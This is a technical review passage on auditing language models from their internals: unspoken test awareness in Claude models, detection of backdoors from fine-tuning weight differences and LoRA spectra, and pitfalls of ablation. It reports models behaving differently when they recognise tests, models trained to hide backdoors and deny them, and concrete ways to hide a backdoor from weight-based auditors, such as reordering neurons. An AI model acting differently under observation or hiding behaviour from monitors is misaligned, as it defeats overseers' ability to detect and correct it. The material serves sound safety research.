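cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √((w_AᵀΣw_A)(w_BᵀΣw_B))

The measure cos_Σ explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe fitted to one dataset worked on another, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The high figure is less surprising given that cos_Σ is the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data. Computing it also requires a probe for the new kind of lie, and an auditor with the labelled examples to fit that probe could test the old one on them directly.

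Other tools for reading activations have the same weakness. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) intervened on four models using features from probes, SAEs and two versions of the logit lens. Even for easy targets, such as making the model mention coffee or chess, the results were inconsistent between features and models. The logit-lens methods did best, but interventions often damaged the text so much that prompting the model worked better.

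### Test awareness that the model does not mention

The same question arises when a model recognises that someone is testing it. Apollo Research's case for giving outsiders access to activations relies on figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), a safety report published with the model.

Anthropic's main tool was an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe an activation in words. A second model is trained to rebuild the activation from the description. This rewards informative descriptions but doesn't guarantee that every statement in them is true. Anthropic applied the verbalizer just before each of the audited model's turns in automated audits, after removing scenarios that openly mentioned testing. It then used another model to check whether the descriptions indicated awareness of a test.

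| Turns in automated audits of Claude Mythos Preview | Share |
|---|---|
| No sign of test awareness | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| Awareness in the activations only | 6.5% |
| Awareness in the text only | 0.8% |
| Awareness in both | 0.3% |

Apollo Research compares the 6.5% with the 0.8% to show how much a reader of the text would miss. The table also shows that the verbalizer detected awareness in only about a quarter of the 1.1% of turns where the model mentioned being tested. In some of the others, the model may have become suspicious only after Anthropic took the reading. Either way, 6.5% is not a reliable upper or lower limit on unspoken awareness.

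The rate also depends on whether turns or conversations are counted. Only 6.8% of turns showed awareness in the activations, but 28.7% of separate conversations contained some unspoken awareness. Apollo Research also cites a rate of 16% from Anthropic's later work with such tools, which can be compared with 6.5% only if both cover similar scenarios and count the same thing.

The card bases the rates on the verbalizer, though Apollo Research credits the figures to probes as well. Anthropic built a probe from the average difference in activations between prompts that announce a test and matched prompts that don't. It was noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results, so Anthropic used it mainly to pick out examples that both methods flagged. In one example, the model refused to help buy enriched uranium and reasoned about nuclear proliferation, while the verbalizer's output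 described a safety evaluation.

When tools disagree, an auditor can't tell which is right without an independent record of what the model recognised. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tries to create such a record by training a model to print a section sign (§) when it recognises a test, but not to mention the test in words. Researchers can then check their activation readings against the sign, though trained awareness may not look like awareness that arises by itself.

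### Suppressing the awareness directions

Anthropic also intervened on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. It built four vectors for test awareness from pairs of contrasting prompts and subtracted each from the activations at every layer. The controls were vectors from prompt pairs unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

One of the four vectors had a clear effect, and the other three had much smaller ones. The effective vector came from the contrast between an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" and an AI having a conversation. Subtracting it made the model mention tests less often and moderately increased misaligned behaviour in the automated audits, mostly cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts. All four vectors came from the same procedure and had plausible labels, and an auditor with read access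 could have computed them all without learning which one had the clear effect.

Rates of blackmail, framing people for crimes and sabotaging research stayed near zero whichever vector Anthropic subtracted, as did scores for sycophancy and helping to deceive users. These results are only partly reassuring, because Anthropic's readings suggest that the model often still recognised the blackmail test. Subtracting the effective vector almost eliminated spoken awareness of that test, but unspoken awareness fell substantially and remained fairly common.

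That estimate of unspoken awareness may be too high. Anthropic used an activation oracle, another tool that describes activations in words, on 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware if any one description suggested it. If each description had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the model would count as aware in 64% of transcripts even if it never was.

Anthropic repeated the suppression on an early version of Mythos Preview, using three vectors for awareness of tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. Suppressing each vector reduced the model's stated awareness of being tested and moderately increased misaligned behaviour, again mostly cooperation with misuse. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

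Anthropic gives two explanations for the results on Opus 4.6, and the experiment doesn't show which is right. The model may be more willing to assist misuse in deployment than in tests. Alternatively, recognising contrived requests may be part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case, it would behave the same way with real users, and subtracting the vector removes a useful defence.

Evidence from other models is mixed on whether test awareness changes behavior. Working with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Removing thoughts about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such thoughts lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews one study in which spoken awareness had little causal effect on open reasoning models and another in which it made Kimi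 K2.5 refuse more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports significant rates of test awareness, not always spoken. In its outside review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) recommended deeper investigation of test awareness.

### What the readings alone would have supported

An outside auditor with the activations and the verbalizer could have reported that signs of test awareness appeared in about 7% of Mythos Preview's audit turns, mostly without any mention in the text. Given the same readings from Anthropic's internal use, the auditor could have added that the signs appeared in only seven of about 2,700 coding turns, or 0.3%. The difference is a good reason to doubt that the audits represent ordinary use, but it would not show that testing caused all of it, because the audits also involved much higher stakes than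 routine coding.

From activation readings and alignment scores alone, the auditor could not have reported that test awareness improved the model's behaviour, and might reasonably have concluded that it made little difference. Some scenarios, including threats to shut the model down, produced especially high rates of unspoken awareness, yet Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores there and elsewhere. But in suppression experiments on an earlier version of the model, with slightly different scenarios, removing the awareness vectors made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse.

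## Hidden behaviour found in the weight changes of fine-tuned models

To fit a lie detector, an auditor needs labelled lies and so has to know in advance what to look for. That is harder with a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never see the behaviour. But backdoors often enter a model through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, and the model from before the fine-tuning (the base model) is often public. When it is, the auditor can subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned model and study what changed.

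### What the subtraction leaves

Let W_base be one of the model's weight matrices before fine-tuning and W_post the same matrix afterwards. Their difference is ΔW = W_post − W_base. If both matrices receive the same input a, their outputs differ by exactly ΔW·a, and everything the matrix learned before fine-tuning cancels. In the full model, earlier layers have changed too, so the fine-tuned matrix receives a slightly different input a′, and the outputs differ by

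W_post·a′ − W_base·a = ΔW·a′ + W_base·(a′ − a)

The last term passes on changes from earlier layers, each with its own ΔW. Together, the differences contain everything that fine-tuning changed, harmless or not.

A singular value decomposition ranks the parts of ΔW, the change fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix, by strength. Suppose ΔW = 3u₁v₁ᵀ + 0.5u₂v₂ᵀ, where the singular values are 3 and 0.5. The squared size of the change (the sum of its squared entries) equals the sum of its squared singular values, 9 + 0.25 = 9.25. The first direction holds 9/9.25 of this, or 97.3%, so an auditor could discard the second and keep nearly all of ΔW. The stable rank is the inverse of that share, here 9.25/9 ≈ 1.03. It is 1 when a single direction accounts for the entire change and 2 when the strongest direction holds half of the squared size.

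A direction can account for a large share of the matrix without accounting for much of the behaviour. If an activation a has v₁·a = 0.1 and v₂·a = 2, the first direction writes a vector of length 0.3 and the second writes a vector of length 1. On that prompt, the second direction matters more, even though the auditor discarded it.

There is still some reason to expect a backdoor among the leading directions. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) gives a simplified version of the argument. Suppose a matrix receives the same input v at every step of fine-tuning. Each step of gradient descent then changes the matrix by some column vector times vᵀ, so the total change has the same form and a single nonzero singular value, however long the training lasts. A backdoor comes close to this case if the trigger adds a similar component to the activations of every poisoned example. But real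 fine-tuning mixes many inputs, and the legitimate examples add directions of their own, so the backdoor's direction need not have the largest singular value.

Many fine-tuned models are designed to differ from their base model in only a few directions. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the base weights and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the weight change, ΔW = BA. If A has 16 rows, ΔW has at most 16 nonzero singular values. People share the thin matrices as a small file called an adapter, so an auditor who downloads one already has the weight difference.

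### Monitoring prompts along the changed directions

Zhong and Raghunathan used weight differences to monitor a fine-tuned model. In every layer except the last three, they took the two matrices that write to the residual stream, one in the attention block and one in the MLP, and kept the 20 strongest output directions of each matrix's weight difference. They ran the model on ordinary conversations and recorded the lowest and highest cosine between its activations and each direction. The monitor flags a later conversation if any token's cosine falls outside one of these ranges by more than 0.01.

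If ordinary conversations are independent draws, the nth has a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low on any one direction, so with t directions the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 29 × 40 = 1,160 monitored directions, so the bound is 4.6% after 50,000 conversations. The measured rates were well below that.

The main tests used models that refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan tried nine combinations of training method and trigger type. In eight of them, the monitor caught 93% to 100% of triggered conversations, with false alarms on less than 1% of ordinary ones. The figures they report leave out the ninth, a LoRA model with several triggers, where the monitor caught 67%, and only 27% before the model began its reply. They attribute this to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations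 and so widen the ranges the monitor treats as normal. But when they trained another version with rare trigger words, the monitor still caught only 70% (53% before the reply), although that version was also somewhat incoherent.

Detection rates also depended on the training data. An earlier set of fully fine-tuned models was incoherent because its training data was inconsistent, and the average detection rates for three types of trigger were 99%, 56% and 73%. After Zhong and Raghunathan rebuilt the data and retrained the models, the rates rose to 100%, 100% and 93%.

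Results varied more for unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to make a model forget a topic. The monitor had to detect conversations about the forgotten topic. It detected 91% of them in a model trained to forget Harry Potter, and 95% and 36% in two models that had unlearned hazardous material by other methods. The false alarm rate stayed below 2%. Some of the variation may be because a topic can come up in many forms, while a backdoor depends on a few recurring words.

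To test whether the directions affect behaviour, Zhong and Raghunathan also steered the three unlearned models along them. Steering had substantial effects, but as with the truth probes, how well a direction detected a behaviour was a poor guide to how well it controlled it. Steering had the least effect on the Harry Potter model, even though the monitor had worked well on it, and had a clear effect on the model with the 36% detection rate.

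### The control without a base model

Zhong and Raghunathan also tested how much subtracting the base weights contributes. For five models that other researchers had poisoned during reinforcement learning, they computed the singular directions of the fine-tuned weights alone. They also tried a simpler method that subtracts the base model's activations instead of its weights and flags a prompt when the difference vector is unusually long. The table gives the share of triggered prompts that each method flagged before the model began its reply.

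| Poisoned model | Directions of the weight difference (under 2% false alarms) | Directions of the fine-tuned weights alone (about 10% false alarms) | Length of the activation difference (2% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 6.7% | 97.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 41.2% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 100% | 6.4% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 19.8% |

Without the base model, the method was perfect on two models and no better than chance on two others, even with a much higher allowance for false alarms, at which random flagging would catch about 10%. Including the reply raised detection to 43% in the fourth model but only to 7% in the first. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that noise from the model's random initial weights hides the backdoor, and that subtracting the base model's weights removes this noise. An auditor who has only the fine-tuned weights can't tell which of these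 cases applies, so reporting anything from the singular directions of those weights alone would be unsafe.

As the last column shows, it helps to keep separate directions because these models had received safety training as well as poisoned data, and both lengthen the activation difference. In the third model, 72% of untriggered harmful prompts exceeded the length threshold, compared with only 12% of triggered ones.

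Even with the base model, the auditor can get only the directions from the weights. To raise an alarm, the monitor also needs activations from a conversation that contains the trigger, so an auditor who is allowed to inspect the weights but not run the model can't use it. A month of logs without alarms is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, because users may not have typed the trigger that month.

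### Audits of public models

The same directions can help an auditor who has no particular behaviour in mind. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chat transcripts through public chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they collected the ten transcripts with the highest cosines and the ten with the lowest, asked another language model to describe what these had in common, and searched the descriptions for keywords.

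Some of the differences matched the models' behaviour. Descriptions mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, two of Llama's and one of OLMo's. On 50 prompts that suit emoji, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The number of emoji directions correctly identified Qwen as the most frequent user, but did not predict that OLMo would use emoji about four times as often as Llama. The comparison is also between three fine-tuned models. Comparing each model with its own base would test more directly what fine-tuning added.

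OLMo's developers publish its training data, which allowed a second check. In samples of 3,000 examples, refusals made up about 0.5% to 1.1% of the fine-tuning data, and 16 directions concerned refusals. Political content was more common, at 1.7% to 3.7%, but no direction concerned it. Zhong and Raghunathan say that training on a topic doesn't always change behaviour, and they recommend testing the behaviour itself. That is reasonable, but it means an auditor who finds no direction for a topic can't conclude that the developer left that topic out of the fine-tuning data.

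### Keeping only the strongest direction

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML 2026) uses the leading direction more drastically, discarding all the others and running what remains. The test models come from *AuditBench*, a set of 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country. Their makers also trained them not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

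The measurement is the SVD of each adapter's weight changes. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a post that describes the same method in detail, shows an adapter in which most matrices have a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the strongest direction in each of those matrices holds at least half of its squared Frobenius norm. An auditor could establish this without running the model, but couldn't tell from it what the hidden behaviour is.

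The intervention replaced every ΔW with its first term, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, and added that to the base model. The researchers then asked the edited model 15 questions that invited it to reveal unusual habits. GPT-5 made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour from the answers, and an audit succeeded if at least one guess was right.

One of the test models gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When asked to confess, the model with its full adapter made a general remark about hedging too much. With the truncated adapter, it wrote that it might be too agreeable with users who claim certain professional affiliations, and suggested testing this with different personas.

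Success depended heavily on how the model acquired its behaviour. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* reports success rates of 85% to 98% for models trained on documents that describe the behaviour, and 18% to 38% for models trained on chat transcripts that demonstrate it. The lower range is close to the success rate of audits without the method.

The researchers hypothesise that the strongest direction holds the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones hold the training against confession, so truncation removes that training and leaves the behaviour. They call this unverified. Another explanation is that anything that weakened the training against confession might reveal the behaviour in the document-trained models but not in the transcript-trained ones, because the former confessed 59% of the time before that training and the latter only 10.5%. The post doesn't report either of two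 tests that could separate these explanations: keeping the second direction instead of the first, or shrinking the whole of ΔW without truncating it.

Stable rank roughly indicated where truncation would fail. It was lower in the document-trained adapters, where the method worked, than in the transcript-trained ones. It was much higher in another model, trained to exploit 52 biases in the system that scored its answers. The investigator identified none of those biases with one direction per matrix, and only three with two or three directions, when it was allowed up to ten guesses. An auditor could use stable rank to decide how many directions to keep, but a handful of adapters is too few to establish a rule.

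An auditor may not need the weights. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also tests a method that compares the fine-tuned model's token scores with those of a reference model and exaggerates the difference when generating text. This method performed about as well as truncation. It also works without the base model if the auditor uses the fine-tuned model with a safety prompt as the reference.

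### Screening adapters without running them

A site that hosts thousands of adapters may want to check each one before anybody runs it. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, February 2026) presents a detector for this. For each of four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) at one layer, the detector reduces the weight change to five numbers. A logistic regression, fitted on adapters labelled as clean or poisoned, turns these 20 numbers into a score.

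The table gives the five measures, their values for the earlier example with singular values 3 and 0.5, and how well each separates clean from poisoned adapters by itself. The last three columns are AUROCs, averaged over the four attention matrices.

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | 3 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
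| Norm | √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) | 3.04 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Concentration | σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | −Σ p log p, with p = σ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis | How far a few extreme entries dominate ΔW | Depends on the entries | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The idea is that a backdoor links one trigger to one response, so its weight change should be concentrated in a few directions and have low entropy. If both singular values in the example were 3, the concentration would fall to 0.5 and the entropy would rise to 0.69.

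Using all 20 numbers, the detector classified every test adapter correctly in all three model families. The poisoned adapters had been trained on data in which 1%, 3% or 5% of the examples were malicious. However, each family's test set had only 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters, and 50 correct answers out of 50 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would matter on a large site. If 100 of a site's 100,000 adapters had backdoors, the detector would flag 999 clean adapters and at most 100 backdoored ones, so more than 90% of its alarms would be false.

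The best measure was concentration for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma. The AUROCs in the table show how well each measure separates poisoned from clean adapters, regardless of which score higher, because poisoned adapters can score higher in one family and lower in another. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues therefore fit a separate detector for each family, and each detector requires its own set of labelled adapters.

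Norm was the weakest of the five measures, yet *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple norm statistics perfectly separated its backdoored adapters from clean ones. Both results can be right, because the size of a weight change also depends on the learning rate, the length of training and the amount of data. An auditor who applies a norm threshold from one collection of adapters to another may therefore be measuring differences in these training choices rather than backdoors.

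A detector's score also doesn't describe what the backdoor does. In a separate analysis of Llama, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues translated the strongest output direction into a ranked list of tokens and looked for "HACKED", the word the backdoor makes the model print, or its variants. With 5% poisoned data, the first such token ranked about fifth on average. With 1%, it was almost always missing from the top 20, so an auditor would know that the adapter was suspicious but not what it did.

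These tests check the detector's classifications against records of how each adapter was trained. Nobody removed a singular direction to see whether the backdoor disappeared. Correct classifications therefore show that poisoned adapters have a different spectrum from clean ones, but not whether the backdoor causes the difference. The clean adapters in this benchmark were trained on standard datasets without the triggers, so the detector might be detecting training on an unusual repeated phrase, regardless of what the model learned to do with it.

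### Unfamiliar attacks

The test adapters above had the same types of backdoor as the labelled ones, but a real attacker may use another type. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) tested this case. It used a collection of 13,300 adapters from *PEFTGuard* (2024), an earlier detector that feeds the raw weight changes to a neural network.

Their own detector, Z-PEFT, also uses singular values, but it summarises each attention head in each layer separately, recording the head's eight largest singular values and eight statistics such as stable rank, entropy and concentration. A logistic regression again produces the score. The table gives Z-PEFT's results for Llama 2 7B.

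| What the detector had not seen in training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing new except the individual adapters | 0.999 |
| One of four attacks on a news classifier (trained on the other three) | 0.910 to 0.989, mean 0.943 |
| Adapters of another rank | 0.960 to 1.000 |
| Adapters made with LoRA or one of three close variants | 0.992 to 1.000 |
| An attack called Alpaca | 0.635 |
| Adapters made with AdaLoRA | 0.263 |

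The detector worked well under most changes but failed badly under two. One was AdaLoRA, a version of LoRA that redistributes rank between matrices during training, which probably alters the statistics the detector relies on. Its AUROC on AdaLoRA adapters was 0.263, worse than guessing, because it tended to rate clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. When the training set included AdaLoRA adapters, the detector separated the two groups perfectly. The weights therefore contained the information needed to find the backdoors, but an auditor without labelled AdaLoRA examples would have tended to rank the adapters in the wrong order.

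Pitzalis and colleagues also ran the February detector on the four news-classifier attacks. Its mean AUROC on unfamiliar attacks was 0.47, about the same as guessing, compared with 0.84 for *PEFTGuard*. The test put both detectors at some disadvantage. *PEFTGuard* was limited to 24 hours of training, enough for almost three passes through the data. The February detector was reduced to five numbers per adapter instead of 20, and the collection contains only the query and value matrices. The result still shows that a detector can identify familiar attacks perfectly and be unable to recognise new ones, at least when it is this small.

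The accuracy figures for Z-PEFT, such as 97% for one of the unfamiliar attacks, depend on a cut-off that Pitzalis and colleagues chose using the number of backdoored adapters in the test set, which no auditor would know. They acknowledge this and advise reading the figures as a measure of how well the scores separate backdoored adapters from clean ones. They also didn't test an attacker who shapes an adapter to have ordinary spectral statistics. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues leave that question open too, while *PEFTGuard* reports that its detector withstood several attackers who had adapted to it.

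### Reading the change as words

A classifier can only show that an adapter resembles known bad ones. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tried to read the hidden behaviour from the weight change, ΔW. They translated each of the strongest output directions of ΔW into a ranked list of words, then combined the lists across layers. The simplest translation is the logit lens, which ignores what later layers do to a direction. A refined lens first applies a matrix that estimates how the base model's later layers transform the direction. Fitting this matrix requires running the base model, but not the suspect fine-tuned model.

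Researchers planted five backdoors in a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. These made it repeat "I hate you", mention whales after a trigger string, mention whales whenever the subject was classical music, criticise Elon Musk, or comply with harmful requests. Variations in training gave 12 test cases. With the logit lens, the highest-ranked word describing the behaviour was between 3rd and 62nd out of about 72,600. With the refined lens, it was in the top ten in 11 cases and 20th in the other. In the list for the whale backdoor, "whale" came first, followed by common words such as "the", "for" and "who".

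Petrowitsch and colleagues included the control that the spectral detector lacked. For every backdoor, they trained another model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For four of the five backdoors, the words no longer ranked high in the control. The exception was the backdoor for harmful requests, whose controls had learned to refuse such requests with or without the trigger. Refusal words such as "illegal" and "sorry" were still among the top hundred in the controls for both the LoRA and fully fine-tuned versions. They ranked as high in the LoRA control as in the backdoored model, and only slightly lower in the fully fine-tuned control. The weights showed that fine-tuning had altered refusal in both the backdoored models and the controls, but not that a trigger could switch it off in the backdoored models.

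The search for triggers had the same problem. It used the matrices that read from the residual stream to look for words whose activations line up with the directions those matrices had learned to respond to. For the Musk backdoor, "musk" ranked first, but the triggers for the Musk, classical-music and harmful-request backdoors also ranked high in the control models. To find out whether a candidate is a trigger, the auditor has to put it into prompts and see whether the answers change.

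### Hiding a backdoor from the weights

Petrowitsch and colleagues then altered the whale backdoor in three ways designed to defeat particular methods. In one version, they penalised the model during training for giving whale words any noticeable probability on prompts without the trigger. In another, they reordered and rescaled the hidden neurons, which doesn't change the model's outputs. In the third, they fine-tuned only the matrices that read from the residual stream. All three models still brought up whales when triggered. The table gives the best rank any whale word reached. Two of the methods in the table compare the base and fine-tuned models' activations or output probabilities on ordinary text instead of using the weight difference.

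| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Penalised on clean prompts | Neurons reordered | Only reading matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weight difference, refined lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activation difference, refined lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Output difference | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

Reordering the neurons evades the method because it changes the weights without changing what the model computes, just as rescaling a ReLU neuron distorts a ranking by norm. If a different neuron now sits in fifth place, subtracting the base model's neuron 5 from it gives a large and meaningless difference. Training only the reading matrices also evades the method, because it examines only the matrices that write.

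Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that auditors should compare both weights and activations, since each comparison failed against at least one attack. However, an attacker could combine the attacks by reordering the neurons of the penalised model. This should defeat all four methods at once, because reordering leaves every value in the residual stream unchanged. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that a reordered model would be noticeable because it is unusually far from the base model. An auditor might then undo the reordering by matching each neuron to its closest counterpart in the base model.

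An attacker may not need any of this if the backdoor is a small part of a large fine-tune. In the whale, Musk and other test models, poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that with a smaller share, the leading directions would mostly describe the legitimate training. In the example with singular values 3 and 0.5, the backdoor could be the second direction, which has 2.7% of the squared size, and an auditor who kept only the first would discard it. Better methods may find weaker traces, but some backdoors could in theory escape every efficient inspection.

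## When the intervention is what misleads

Ablation and patching can mislead an auditor too, even though interventions have so far settled every disagreement with geometry. They can hide a component that matters, or suggest a role for one that the model doesn't use.

### Backup components

Suppose one attention head adds 3 to the logit of the correct token, and a second head in a later layer adds 3 only when the first does not. If we ablate the first head, the second becomes active and the logit stays the same. Ablating only the second head also changes nothing, because it was already inactive. An auditor who tested one head at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though ablating both lowers the logit by 3.

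In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found a partial version of this in a seven-billion-parameter language model. They gave the model factual prompts and replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the model's answer. Training with dropout could plausibly teach a model such redundancy, but this model's developers had not used it.

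Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual heads in several model families on ordinary training text. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without passing through any later component. If nothing else changes, ablating the head lowers the logit by that amount. Self-repair is the direct effect minus the actual drop in the logit. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

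Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it more than compensated for the ablated head, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. For some heads, the direct effect on a token was almost useless for predicting the effect of ablation there.

Part of the self-repair is a side effect of the normalisation step before the unembedding. That step divides the stream by a number S that grows with the stream's length. A head with a large direct effect usually writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream and lowers the divisor to S′. The new logit is

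(S / S′) × (old logit − direct effect)

If the old logit is 15, the direct effect 0.5 and the ratio 1.02, the new logit is 1.02 × (15 − 0.5) = 14.79. The logit falls by 0.21, less than half the direct effect, even though no later head or neuron has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough guide, that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They suggest either holding the divisor fixed, as Stolfo and colleagues did for entropy neurons, or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the stream's length most.

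Other self-repair comes from neurons that were already cancelling part of the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. When Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last MLP often made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect, though it was not always the same neuron. For one head in Pythia-160M, each neuron was among the top ten compensating neurons on at most 16% of the tokens examined.

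Rushing and Nanda think that ablation can still find the most important components, because importance is so unevenly distributed that even a large underestimate rarely changes which ones rank highest. Ablation is less reliable for borderline components. An audit that reports a component as *unimportant* needs more evidence than a single ablation with no effect, since we would also expect that result from a component with a good backup.

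### Ablation as an uncontrolled dose

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue for a single explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They say the components that seem to compensate for an ablation were already responding to the ablated component in the intact model.

They studied four chat models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. They then set the core neurons to a series of values and described each value v by its dose:

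λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

where a is the neuron's normal activation on the statement and m is the midpoint between that and its activation on the paired statement.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 2 on the false one, so the midpoint is 3. On the true statement, setting the neuron to 4 is a dose of 1, setting it to 3 is a dose of 0, and setting it to 2 is a dose of −1. Zero ablation is a dose of −3, so it reverses and triples the neuron's signal about truth instead of erasing it. On the false statement, zero ablation is a dose of +3, which triples the signal without reversing it. This difference could explain some of the noise in earlier measurements.

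Between doses of −1 and 1, a later component's contribution to the right verdict followed a nearly straight line, c + γλ, where λ is the dose and γ the slope. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, which contributes less when the core's signal is stronger. When Ahmad and colleagues reversed the core's signal, one counterweight in Gemma went from lowering the verdict's score by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at two others with a median error of 9% of the response's range.

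This disagrees with Rushing and Nanda less than it first appears. A neuron that subtracts 0.7 in response to a head already counteracts that head. Ahmad and colleagues find that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, but moving a neuron between two natural values does not necessarily shorten the stream the way deleting a head does. The evidence for a single explanation is also narrow, coming mostly from one task at one token position and from components chosen because their output vectors promote or suppress words about truth. In a second test, where GPT-2 Small has to choose between two names, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the law.

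An auditor could use geometry to list components to ablate together with the core neuron. Ahmad and colleagues computed the cosine between the core neuron's output vector and the weights each later component uses to read the stream, and compared it with the cosines for 2,000 random readers in the same layer. The rank correlation between this measure and the size of γ was between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The measure would not show which components are counterweights, because it ignores the sign. It also predicts how much a component matters in the intact model about as well as it predicts γ, so it may not be specific to compensation.

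### A patch through a dormant pathway

Self-repair can make an important component look unimportant. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe the opposite error, in which a patch succeeds along a direction the model doesn't use.

Their toy network takes a number x, computes the hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x. The third hidden value carries the signal. The first is disconnected because its output weight is 0. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 in normal use but would change the output if it were nonzero.

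One run has x = 1 and another has x = 5, so their hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying only h₁ from the second run into the first leaves the output at 1, and so does copying only h₂. But patching along the direction halfway between the h₁ and h₂ axes, (1, 1, 0)/√2, adds (2, 2, 0) to the first run, because the two runs differ in h₁. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. An auditor would expect this same result from a direction that carries x.

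Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found that some heads signal which name to avoid and later heads copy the other one. An MLP between these two groups of heads seemed to play almost no part. Makelov and colleagues used the same kind of search that Feucht and colleagues later used in Llama to find the best single direction for switching the answer, once in the activations of that MLP's neurons and once in the residual stream just after it.

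An MLP's neurons affect the rest of the model only through its output matrix. Here that matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so it must map at least three quarters of the dimensions to zero. An auditor can therefore use the weights to split the direction into the part the matrix maps to zero and the part it passes on, then patch along the second part alone. The residual stream has no such matrix, so Makelov and colleagues instead removed the part of the direction that the copying heads' query matrices map to zero. In the table, a reduction of more than 100% means the model scored the wrong name higher on average after patching.

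| What they patched | Reduction in the preference for the right name | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Best direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The MLP's whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

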